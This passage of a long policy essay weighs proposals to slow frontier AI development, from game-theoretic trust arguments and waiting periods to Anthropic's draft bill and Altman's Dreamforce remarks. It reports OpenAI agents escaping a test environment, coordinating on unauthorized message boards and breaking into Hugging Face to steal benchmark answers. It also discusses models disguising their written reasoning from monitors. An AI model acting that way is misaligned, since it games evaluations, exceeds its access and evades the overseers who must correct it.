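from speeding up. Slowing down is better when *p* is above one half. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will keep a promise to slow down, A expects 2.2 from slowing down and 2.4 from speeding up, so it races.

Verification can change this in two ways. If outside evaluators working inside B confirm that it has slowed down, A might raise its estimate to 80%. A then expects 3.4 from slowing down and 2.8 from racing. Evaluators could also limit A's losses if B cheats, because A could speed up again before it fell far behind if they reported the cheating within days. Suppose that raises A's payoff when B cheats from 1 to 1.8. Slowing down is then worthwhile whenever *p* is above one sixth, so A could try it even if it had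 little trust in B.

Some companies may have worse motives than those assumed in the table. Suppose A would get 5, instead of 3, by speeding up while B slows down, perhaps because it could take most of the market. Then A does better by speeding up no matter what B does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and A would still gain by speeding up after verifying that B had slowed down.

A penalty helps in that case. If cheating brings a fine of 2, and evaluators catch it with probability *q*, racing yields 5 − 2*q* against a slow rival and 2 − 2*q* against a fast one. Slowing down yields 4 and 1, so it is better in both cases once evaluators catch more than half of all cheating. But someone must have the power to impose the fine, which a voluntary agreement does not provide.

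A promise is harder to trust when more companies have to keep it. If six companies each independently have a 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all six keep it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Amodei gives this as his reason for wanting a law. Stanton quotes him as writing that even if most companies behave safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company".

Some critics think Anthropic should stop anyway. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and writes that Amodei wants to slow the car when he needs to stop it. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their rivals do. He belongs to a camp that wants the companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness",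 in which he also includes Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

In the table, a company that stops alone gets the worst result and the race continues. The case for stopping therefore depends on the second half of the slogan. If Anthropic, the most valuable AI company in the world, shut down its training out of fear, governments might finally act, or the remaining companies might carry on without it. Stopping would be a gamble, and much would depend on how many of Anthropic's customers and researchers moved to OpenAI.

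### Who would check?

A waiting period is easier to verify than most kinds of slowdown, because an inspector only needs to know which model a company is using and when the period began. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the company compute a hash of the model, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, and file it with an auditor. The company could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and eventually as many as 90.

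If the company later deployed a different version, the fingerprints wouldn't match, even if only one of the model's billions of weights had changed. The company would not have to reveal the weights to anyone. It could keep training during the wait, because banning training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter a harmful model already in circulation.

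However, a fingerprint can't show that a company is using a model it never filed. Somebody has to look at what is running on the company's computers, which is a good argument for embedded evaluators. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Anthropic's offer includes desks, badges and laptops for evaluators, and a contract that lets them publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

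The media scholar Dave Karpf doubts that this would make the evaluators independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earned a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff would eventually apply for one of those jobs, and the money for an equal salary would probably come from Anthropic's own backers. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's false accounts while earning large fees from the company.

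METR's record so far offers evidence for each side. Its review of Anthropic's August risk report was critical, which one would not expect from a captured auditor. But Anthropic could have vetoed that review, and it redacted much of the evidence in a later METR assessment. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's review of the August report also does not show what would happen if a bad report threatened a profitable release.

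Karpf argues more broadly that companies should not set their own pace, and would rather have existing regulators act. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says that agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly by requiring rivals to do what it already does. Four days after Karpf's article, Thompson (2026) wrote in *Frontier Overhangs* that pacing might be sincere but would also be strategically useful to the leading companies.

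A rule can help Anthropic and still make everyone safer, so these motives don't settle whether the proposals are good, but they are a reason to have someone else write the details. Karpf accused Amodei of wanting the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. That was already a little unfair in September and is harder to defend after November. Who pays the evaluators is still a problem, but a government could meet much of Karpf's objection by charging every frontier company a fee and hiring the evaluators itself.

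### How much time would it buy?

Extra time helps only if researchers have a plan for using it, which is why Amodei rejected the 2023 letter but now wants to slow down. Ball lists four areas he wants researchers to work on: running training and monitoring more carefully, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and better tests. Better tests have become more urgent because more capable models may get better at appearing aligned.

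This list of research areas is a reasonable start, but nobody can promise that a year of work on them would be enough. Britain's AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

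Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two", but his proposed waiting period would probably gain much less. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which produced "AI 2027". Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the group's forecasting model to estimate the effect of a 60 to 90 day wait that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. The median estimates are a delay of about two months for the full automation of AI research and three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work, though the ranges are very wide.

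Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new model. Häggström assumes six more generations of models before humans lose control, so a 14-day wait would delay this by 6 × 14 = 84 days if all progress stopped during each wait. Under the same assumptions, a 60-day wait would delay it by 360 days. The modeled delays are less than half as long because the company continues its research during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

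If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of nearly six months. Amodei's outline would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, so his plan allows this, but it is much longer than 60 days. The AI Futures Project has suggested letting only models at least nine months old help with AI research.

Lifland would also limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He prefers this to another of Amodei's ideas, which is to block models that reach certain capabilities unless safety has improved to match. Evaluators can measure computing power, but they would often disagree about whether safety had improved enough. The drawback of the limit is that researchers may find ways to do more with the computing power they have.

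### China, competition law and lost benefits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that China would not join a pause. Amodei takes the danger seriously but thinks democracies can slow down and still stay ahead. Stanton reports that Amodei suggests blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping Chinese developers from renting foreign data centers, protecting model weights from theft, and cracking down on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

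A plan to slow AI development by a year or two while keeping America's lead over China depends on how well export controls work. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so the slowdown would use up all of it unless the controls slowed China as well. They might, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips.

Lifland goes further and would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. This plan answers Bessent better than a permanent one-sided pause would, but it still requires a president to give up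 part of the lead before knowing whether China will agree, and China would have a reason to prolong the negotiations while it caught up.

Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September, during a Chinese state visit, to set up a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not itself slow AI development, but the two governments could build on it, and it might help them learn whether they can believe each other.

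Verification would be hardest between governments. Anthropic can give METR access, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors into its best laboratories. Large data centers are easier to find and count than lines of code, so a treaty might limit computing power instead of the capabilities of each country's models. Even then, each government would want to know how the other was using its permitted chips.

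Competition law is another obstacle. If the largest companies in an industry agree to hold back their products, they may be breaking laws against cartels, which exist to stop firms from doing this for profit. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult, and Ball reports that he wants a narrow waiver from the US government. A waiver that covered only safety limits and required every agreement to be published would be hard to use for fixing prices. A law setting the limits would avoid the problem, since each company would be obeying the government, not making a deal with its competitors.

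Delay also means going without AI's benefits for longer. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so even a short delay might mean more people die. The number of deaths would depend on the proposal. A waiting period that set progress back by four months might postpone cures by about as long. A permanent ban on superintelligence could lead to far more deaths if the cures require superintelligence, but very few if better versions of today's models can find them.

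### From the accord to Anthropic's bill

The first official response was a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This was a big change for Trump, who had called fears of extinction a hoax two weeks earlier, but the signers accepted no limit on the speed of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

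In October, Politico published the confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report such a risk. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

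A threshold of fifty casualties is low for a technology that might kill everyone, but the word "imminent" is a problem. Coxon fears a chain of models, each helping to build a more capable one. An early model in that chain may be unable to hurt anybody itself, so the government would have no grounds to block it, even if nobody could control the model two steps later. The payment rule doesn't answer Karpf's objection, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

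Safety advocates were furious. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained the policies it had been advocating since June. Amodei had called for mandatory testing in an essay that month, and the headline of Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) does not suggest such a high bar for blocking a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company promised within days to rewrite the part that would override state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

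Amodei's November outline is stronger than the draft. It would let the government block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", even if the harm was not imminent, and also block training inside the company. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had obeyed the new law. Perhaps the backlash changed Anthropic's position, or perhaps Amodei was always willing to go further than the people drafting the bill. Either way, it is easier to write a strong outline than a strong bill, because nobody has had to negotiate over the outline yet.

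### What Anthropic did on its own

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow. Anthropic can still use the model for safety research during those two weeks. It also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January to improve security and alignment.

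According to Parekh, the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei describes all of these steps as experiments, and none is a permanent commitment.

Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. He estimates that the later pretraining run, which sounds like a bigger sacrifice, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the model's figure is a little too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

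Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors either expected the delay to cost very little or liked something else in the essay. Häggström found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

The step is useful even though it lasts only 14 days, because a small slowdown that others can see can build trust at little risk. If OpenAI doesn't follow, Anthropic has lost two weeks, but if it does, each company has a reason to expect the other to keep a longer promise. However, Anthropic has not promised to adopt the 60 to 90 days alone, and the 14 days will build little trust unless somebody outside the company confirms them.

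### Britain's proposal

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Burnham gave the plan a central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), called on nations to support it urgently. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), Burnham's planned agreement, the Manchester Compact, would ask for independent checks on safety, reports of incidents and a way for humans to intervene.

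The compact has the widest reach of the proposals and would demand the least. A government could sign it without slowing anything down, which is probably why China and the United States might both do so. It is also hard to tell when a government has broken a principle as general as human control. Incident reporting could be more valuable, because governments that tell each other about their failures might later agree on limits.

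### Which commitments bind anyone?

Very few of these measures are legally binding. The 2023 letter bound nobody, Coxon has only suggested a ban, and the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) points out that the White House accord creates no legally binding rules, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the administration was considering giving it legal force. Britain has not yet negotiated the Manchester Compact, and G20 agreements are normally political promises.

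Anthropic can end its 14-day wait at any time. Its contract with embedded evaluators may be the nearest thing to a binding commitment, because a contract gives the other party rights. But that contract covers what the evaluators can see and publish, and does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how fast they may improve their models.

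The best chance of a binding rule in the United States is the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that Republicans might now be willing to work with them on AI safety. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto any bill they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so it would need many Republican votes.

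## Was Altman's Dreamforce talk a reply to Coxon?

Altman's talk was only loosely a reply to Coxon. Coxon's thread was a large part of the week's news, and Altman's interviewer asked him about that news. But most of what Altman said on 15 September repeated worries he had voiced before Coxon resigned, and his most pointed remark fits Anthropic's conditions for slowing down better than it fits anything in the thread. Altman names neither Coxon nor Amodei in the published quotations from the talk. His headline remark, "the world is right to be afraid", was about AI companies becoming too powerful, not about extinction.

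### What OpenAI's leaders had said before the thread

On 2 September, six days before Coxon resigned, Altman said that OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety" (Axios, 2026). This was a forecast and did not commit OpenAI to anything. Amodei's essay on pacing came out ten days after the remark. Altman was also promoting GPT-6 Astra. At a preview, he told customers he expected it to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters".

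His worry about concentrated power was older. By August he was saying that society, not a few companies, should steer AI. He accepted that AI might escape human control, but he also worried that people nervous about this would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE thought the remark was almost certainly a veiled reference to Amodei. If that is right, Altman's warnings about power were partly a criticism of rivals who talk about safety more than he does.

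Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was more specific in *An Alien Mind*, which he published two days before the thread. He admitted that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, and he explained why OpenAI was pressing on. According to *Altman 对话 Benioff*, an account of the Dreamforce talk on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had focused its research on recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

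He also wrote that OpenAI's main hope for alignment, monitoring the reasoning that models write out, was becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it, so a model might eventually write reasoning that looks innocent and do something else.

OpenAI's chief scientist had therefore said publicly that the company was pursuing the development Coxon fears most while its best way of checking on that development was weakening. Coxon had not yet posted his thread, so it can't have forced that admission.

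### The week between the thread and the talk

OpenAI declined to comment on the thread, but according to 钛媒体, Altman backed Amodei's essay on X within hours and promised that OpenAI would bring in embedded evaluators too.

Altman then wrote his own post, which Scribner reported on 14 September. It describes two ways AI "could go very badly". In the first, humans lose control of AI. Altman called this "unacceptable" and wrote that OpenAI was "unapologetically on Team Humanity". In the second, one person, company or country uses a very powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else, which he thought could be "extremely dystopian". He wanted to steer a "narrow middle path" between the two. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) adds that he welcomed a federal framework for AI safety.

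The path is narrow because a remedy for one danger can make the other worse. Suppose a government allowed only two companies to train frontier models. Inspectors would have fewer laboratories to watch, so an accident might be less likely, but those two companies would become very powerful. If every company and university could train such models instead, nobody would dominate, but any one of them might lose control. Coxon's thread is mostly about loss of control. Altman gave equal weight to loss of control and concentration of power, which suits a company whose critics want the government to restrict it.

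On the morning of the talk, Fortune published *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), an interview of Altman by its editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell. Altman said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, and must be willing to pause, slow down or hold back its strongest systems until it had one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Here it would have to show that people can control and monitor the model and that it does what they intend.

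The principle is close to something Coxon had asked for. He wanted companies to show "extraordinary confidence" before racing ahead, and a safety case similarly puts the burden of proof on the developer. Altman's version leaves open who decides whether the case is good enough. If OpenAI judges its own safety case, a private company still makes the decision, which is the arrangement Coxon objected to.

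The interview also contains the closest Altman came to commenting on the thread. When Shontell mentioned "a wild week of news", he replied, "They're all wild now." He said he had spent almost a decade getting ready for this, that many more people were now grappling with the issues, and that he was "mostly grateful" for a conversation "the world is overdue for". Coxon was probably the main reason so many people had joined that conversation that week, so Altman was in effect politely welcoming the attention Coxon had attracted. His reply didn't address Coxon's accusation that OpenAI was gambling with people's lives.

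### Amodei and Huang at the same event

Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual customer conference, drew more than 43,000 people to San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026). It was not a neutral place to debate safety. *AI progress and responsibility* (Albertson, 2026) reports that Amodei's and Huang's appearances in the opening keynote were meant to promote new Salesforce products built with their companies' models. Salesforce also invests in some AI companies, according to *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (Herrera, 2026).

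Amodei told Benioff that his biggest shock had been the pace of progress in both the technology and the economy. He said Anthropic "may not have had this big high profile incident" but surely wasn't perfect, and that it should improve its own practices before organizing the rest of the industry around common standards. He was presumably referring to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. His modesty was appropriate, since Anthropic had published an assessment of break-ins by its own models six days earlier.

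Huang disagreed with slowing down. He said that choosing between speed and safety was a "false choice" because safety is an "engineering problem". A company that loses confidence in a product should "take a pause", he said, but "we don't need new laws or regulations". This is sensible advice for a product whose faults show up in testing, but less helpful for one that may detect that it is being tested. Huang also had a lot to lose from a slowdown, since Nvidia sells the chips that train these models. Nvidia was also buying Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. It agreed to the deal on 3 September, for about $12.9 billion, 钛媒体 reports.

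### What Benioff asked, and how Altman answered

Altman spoke later that day at the Yerba Buena Center for the Arts. Salesforce posted the recording on YouTube, and Constantin gives the fullest account in English.

Benioff asked what was behind the past few days. He did not need to name Coxon for the audience to understand him, but his question could equally refer to Amodei's essay, the politicians' reactions or Altman's own post. Altman took it as a question about technology and said the models had improved faster than people expected. He said the model behind ChatGPT at its launch "could barely carry on a conversation", while models now write complicated software and prove Millennium Prize problems.

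He also compared OpenAI's recent models with mathematicians. According to 钛媒体, he put GPT-5.5 at about the level of an ordinary professor, GPT-5.6 among the top 1% or 2% of professors, and Astra a little higher, and said an internal model could do things that the world's best mathematicians cannot. These models followed one another so closely that, if the comparison is roughly right, it explains the alarm better than any resignation does.

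Then he named the same two dangers as in his post, "a loss of control accident" and too much concentration of power. His example of the first was the Hugging Face incident, which he called the worst accident OpenAI had seen. He said a model broke out of its test environment, got into Hugging Face's systems and took the answers to a benchmark. He blamed poor alignment, saying OpenAI had taught the model to get the highest score but not that it must never escape, hack or steal to get it.

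Altman's account was frank for a chief executive at a customer conference, but it made the incident sound simpler than it was. Outside investigators found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that many had coordinated through a shared message board, which is much more worrying than a single model cheating in a test.

Altman also drew a lesson about open models, which anyone can download and run. He said the industry obviously shouldn't stop them, but that open models able to do serious damage were not far off and large cyber threats were coming. He did not say how serious these dangers would be or how soon they would arrive. 钛媒体 pointed out that the model that had actually escaped was one of OpenAI's own closed models.

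Altman mentioned recursive self-improvement only in passing, though Coxon's first post had accused OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". If Altman had set out to answer Coxon, he would probably have discussed that charge.

### What is the world right to be afraid of?

According to 钛媒体, the famous line came after Altman rejected the idea that technology is neutral, using social media as an example. 赵 reports in *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that Altman called short videos dangerous but not evil and said he wouldn't let his own child watch them.

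He went on to describe a real fear that some AI companies "could get too much power", influence the economy unduly and "push a worldview out on people". The next sentence in Constantin's account is "And I think the world is right to be afraid of this", where "this" refers to the power of AI companies. The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *OpenAI-chef* (2026), citing TechRadar, links the line to the same fear. The headline of TechRadar's own report, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* by Moore (2026), continues "of AI influence".

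Readers of other outlets could easily have got a different impression. Martin (2026), in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*, puts the line directly after Altman's remark that it no longer takes much imagination to see "how this could go wrong". In that order, "this" seems to mean AI in general. But B.T. connects the remark about imagination with the Hugging Face incident, so the two quotations seem to come from different parts of the conversation.

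The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) goes further, quoting Altman as saying that the world should fear both "loss-of-control accidents" and the centralization of AI in a few hands. The wording differs from every other report's, and the quotation looks like a paraphrase. It is a reasonable summary of his views, since he had named both dangers that day, but it does not reliably show what he said the world was right to fear.

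Without this distinction, people might cite the line as the head of OpenAI agreeing with Coxon about extinction. Altman's concession was narrower. It was also rather odd, because OpenAI is among the few companies that could gain the power he described. A listener could take it as a confession or as a warning about Anthropic. His August complaint about people who would trade liberty for safety makes the second interpretation plausible, but he may well have meant both.

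### Accidents and aviation

Altman also said that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology". He wanted AI companies to report accidents openly and learn from each one, as aviation does. The News International reports that he named two American agencies as models, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). 赵 presents the aviation comparison as Altman's, while 钛媒体 says Benioff offered it and Altman did not take it up directly. Altman may have come back to it later in the conversation.

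Aviation is a good model for investigating incidents like the one in July. After a crash, NTSB investigators who don't work for the airline or the manufacturer find out what happened and publish their conclusions, so a fault that brings down one aircraft can lead to repairs on every aircraft of that type. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, and an independent AI investigator who heard about it then might have recommended changes before the attack.

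The comparison also supports regulation more than Altman may have intended. Airlines do not investigate their own crashes, and the FAA can ground an aircraft without the manufacturer's agreement. The United States has no equivalent for AI, so copying aviation would mean creating an authority that can overrule AI companies.

Learning from accidents would fail completely in the case Coxon fears. Aviation became safe over decades because people could study each crash and apply what they learned. If an AI system took permanent control, nobody would be able to apply the lesson. Investigating small accidents can still help prevent a large one if the small ones happen first and resemble it.

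### An appeal for trust

"The world should trust that we are going to do the right thing," Altman said, because it is right and because "we feel the magnitude of this". In 钛媒体's account, he was arguing against companies that say they will be responsible only if the others are, which he called part of the problem. Without that context, the quotation sounds like a request for blind faith. Altman argued that the public would rather hear that a company will act safely whatever its rivals do.

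If he meant this literally, it was a bigger commitment than Amodei's, because a company that waits for its rivals before slowing down may never slow down. A company that slows down regardless might lose customers, but it can't use its competitors as an excuse. According to Martin, Altman also said that companies would "slow down or stop" if they couldn't keep "alignment and safety way ahead of capabilities".

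By that standard OpenAI should arguably have been slowing down already, because "way ahead" is hard to reconcile with what Pachocki had admitted nine days earlier. OpenAI had paused some training in August after the Hugging Face attack, but by the end of the month it had begun training a model significantly stronger than Astra. Altman could cite the pause as evidence that the rule worked, though a skeptic could reply that OpenAI applied it for two weeks, after its models had attacked another company.

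Altman also vouched for companies he does not control. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Deccan Chronicle, quotes him as "very confident" in OpenAI's ability to develop AI safely and in "our industry's ability". He may know enough about OpenAI to justify that confidence, but he has much less reason to be confident about xAI or a Chinese developer. One careless company could be enough to cause the accident he described.

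The same day, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers in Washington that the company supported one part of the FRONTIER Act, 钛媒体 reports. That part would require frontier developers to hire licensed outside verifiers, who would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent catastrophic risk. Headlines about the industry policing itself left out OpenAI's support for this. OpenAI did not endorse the whole bill, and Lehane saw no need for the competition-law exemption that Amodei wanted. Still, it was the first time the company had backed compulsory outside assessment at the federal level, so Altman was not asking people to rely on trust alone.

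### How the press linked the talk to Coxon

Most outlets gave the talk some background, and they chose different events.

| Outlet or author | Linking words | Event they point to |
|---|---|---|
| The BBC, as reported by Constantin | "the first time he had spoken publicly since" the resignation post went viral | Coxon's thread |
| Martin | "his first public comments since a post went viral last week" | Coxon's thread |
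| The News International | "followed renewed scrutiny of frontier AI labs after Jacob Coxon" | Coxon's thread |
| Deccan Chronicle | Amodei "set off the latest debate" | Amodei's essay |
| 赵 | A direct response to the industry's recent debate (translated) | Amodei's essay |

"Since" and "followed" show the order of events but not that one caused the other, though many readers will have assumed it did. Only The News International treats the talk as an answer to Coxon. It writes that Altman "didn't seek to deflect this criticism" and accepted part of it, citing the doubtful version of the quotation about fear.

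The BBC's "first time" is also true only in a narrow sense. Dreamforce may have been Altman's first appearance on a stage since the thread, but he had already posted on X about Amodei's essay and about the two dangers. Fortune had reported on 12 September that he wanted common safety standards and cooperation between the United States and China. By the next day Wallstreetcn had published a headline in which he said he would rather ruin OpenAI's share sale than go ahead if AI threatened human survival.

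Martin also misquotes the thread, writing that Coxon claimed AI could "kill all humans" by the end of the decade "if left unchecked". The words "kill all humans" are Hubinger's, and neither man's post includes the condition "if left unchecked". A reader of the article would think Altman was responding to a prediction that Coxon never made.

### A reply to Coxon, a reply to Amodei, or the same line as before?

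The case that Altman was replying to Coxon rests mainly on timing. He spoke a week after the thread, and Benioff's question invited a response to it. His appeal for trust would make sense as an answer to "neither company is acting responsibly", and his promise to slow down or stop would answer the charge of gambling. Their concerns about power also overlap to some extent, because Coxon had objected to private companies making a decision that affects everyone. But Coxon was worried about companies risking everyone's lives, while Altman was worried about what companies could do with AI that worked. Altman didn't name Coxon, and in the reported quotations he said nothing about extinction, Coxon's deadline or a ban.

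Amodei's essay explains Altman's criticism of companies that attach conditions to safety much better than Coxon's warning does. Coxon had not said that a company should be responsible only if others were, but Amodei's plan depends on other companies for everything after its first step. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was willing to slow down only if the whole industry did. People in the hall who had read the essay probably thought of Anthropic when they heard the criticism. 钛媒体 presents it as Altman's reservation about a plan he otherwise supported.

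It was slightly unfair as a description of Amodei, who had promised to let in evaluators without waiting for anyone. Here too Altman named no one, saying only "some companies".

Altman had said most of the rest before. He had predicted on 2 September that safety would set the pace, and he described the two dangers almost word for word as he had in his post. His concern about power went back at least to 2023, when he told a Bloomberg conference that people should not trust him and that control of AI must be democratized, as Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* reported at the time. He might well have given nearly all of the Dreamforce talk even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

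The continuation reading therefore best explains what Altman said, but it doesn't explain why so many people listened. Without the thread, Benioff might have spent longer on software, and newspapers might not have covered a conversation at a Salesforce conference. 赵 reports that Altman said he was disappointed by how people were framing the issue. Coxon may have influenced that remark more than any other part of the talk, if Altman had the week's headlines about extinction in mind.

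### Should the world trust AI companies?

Gary Marcus was waiting to go on the BBC that evening when it played clips of Altman, Huang and Bernie Sanders. He found none of them credible and was hardest on Altman. In *Sam Altman says trust me* (Marcus, 2026), he points to a long pause after the word "feel" in the sentence about trust, which he interprets as Altman working out how to bluff his way to the end. A pause is weak evidence, since people also hesitate when choosing their words carefully.

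Marcus's argument is stronger when he turns to Altman's own past. Three years earlier, a Bloomberg reporter had asked Altman why people should trust him with so much power, and he had answered, "You shouldn't." Altman could reply that his point in 2023 was about institutions, and that he wanted the public to share control rather than depend on one man's good character. But that reply makes the change in his position more noticeable, because by 2026 OpenAI had become far more powerful, the public had not gained control of it, and he was asking for the trust he had once told people to withhold.

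Other critics objected to how AI is governed more than to Altman himself. Martin reports that Sanders complained about a few extremely rich people making the decisions about AI, and that Steve Bannon thought the public could not trust tech oligarchs to regulate themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that leaving the industry unregulated meant "rolling dice with immense risks".

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, offered a defense that does not depend on companies having good intentions. He wrote on X after the talk that any company neglecting alignment "will fall behind", and that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. This argument has some merit. Customers don't want to buy an agent that deletes files or attacks strangers, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the misbehavior that customers notice.

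Those incentives are weakest against the outcome Coxon fears most. A model that behaved well only until it was powerful enough to stop would still sell well in the meantime. Liability, like prosecution, would come too late after an extinction. It also deters a company only up to what the company is worth. If a company caused damage ten times its value, it would go bankrupt and the victims would bear the rest.

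Benioff took a middle position when Herrera interviewed him after the talk. He dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity but wanted companies held responsible before people get hurt, and he suggested using product liability law, as with cars. He declined to say whether governments should regulate AI. He argued that companies should hold themselves responsible because "Only [tech] companies know what's going on in their lab," though that is an equally good reason to send in inspectors.

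David Sacks, the White House adviser, told developers who wanted to slow down to "go ahead" and stop "pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to The News International. He was attacking both Altman and Amodei, but he and Altman agreed that a company that believes in safety should not wait for its rivals. Altman's rule would be much easier to believe if OpenAI had said in advance which test result would make it stop and had let someone outside the company read the result.

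### "Some harm" in October

Altman returned to the subject in an interview with Politico in early October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that he thought AI's benefits justified accepting some harm and that he still disagreed with Anthropic about regulation. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*, similarly reports his view that people must accept some harm if they want AI.

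At Dreamforce Altman had predicted that some accidents would be unavoidable, but in October he was saying that people should put up with them, which is a judgment about what the benefits are worth. That judgment is defensible for ordinary harm. Cars typically kill around 40,000 Americans a year, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. If AI helped to cure common diseases, most people would probably tolerate a fair amount of fraud and some broken software.

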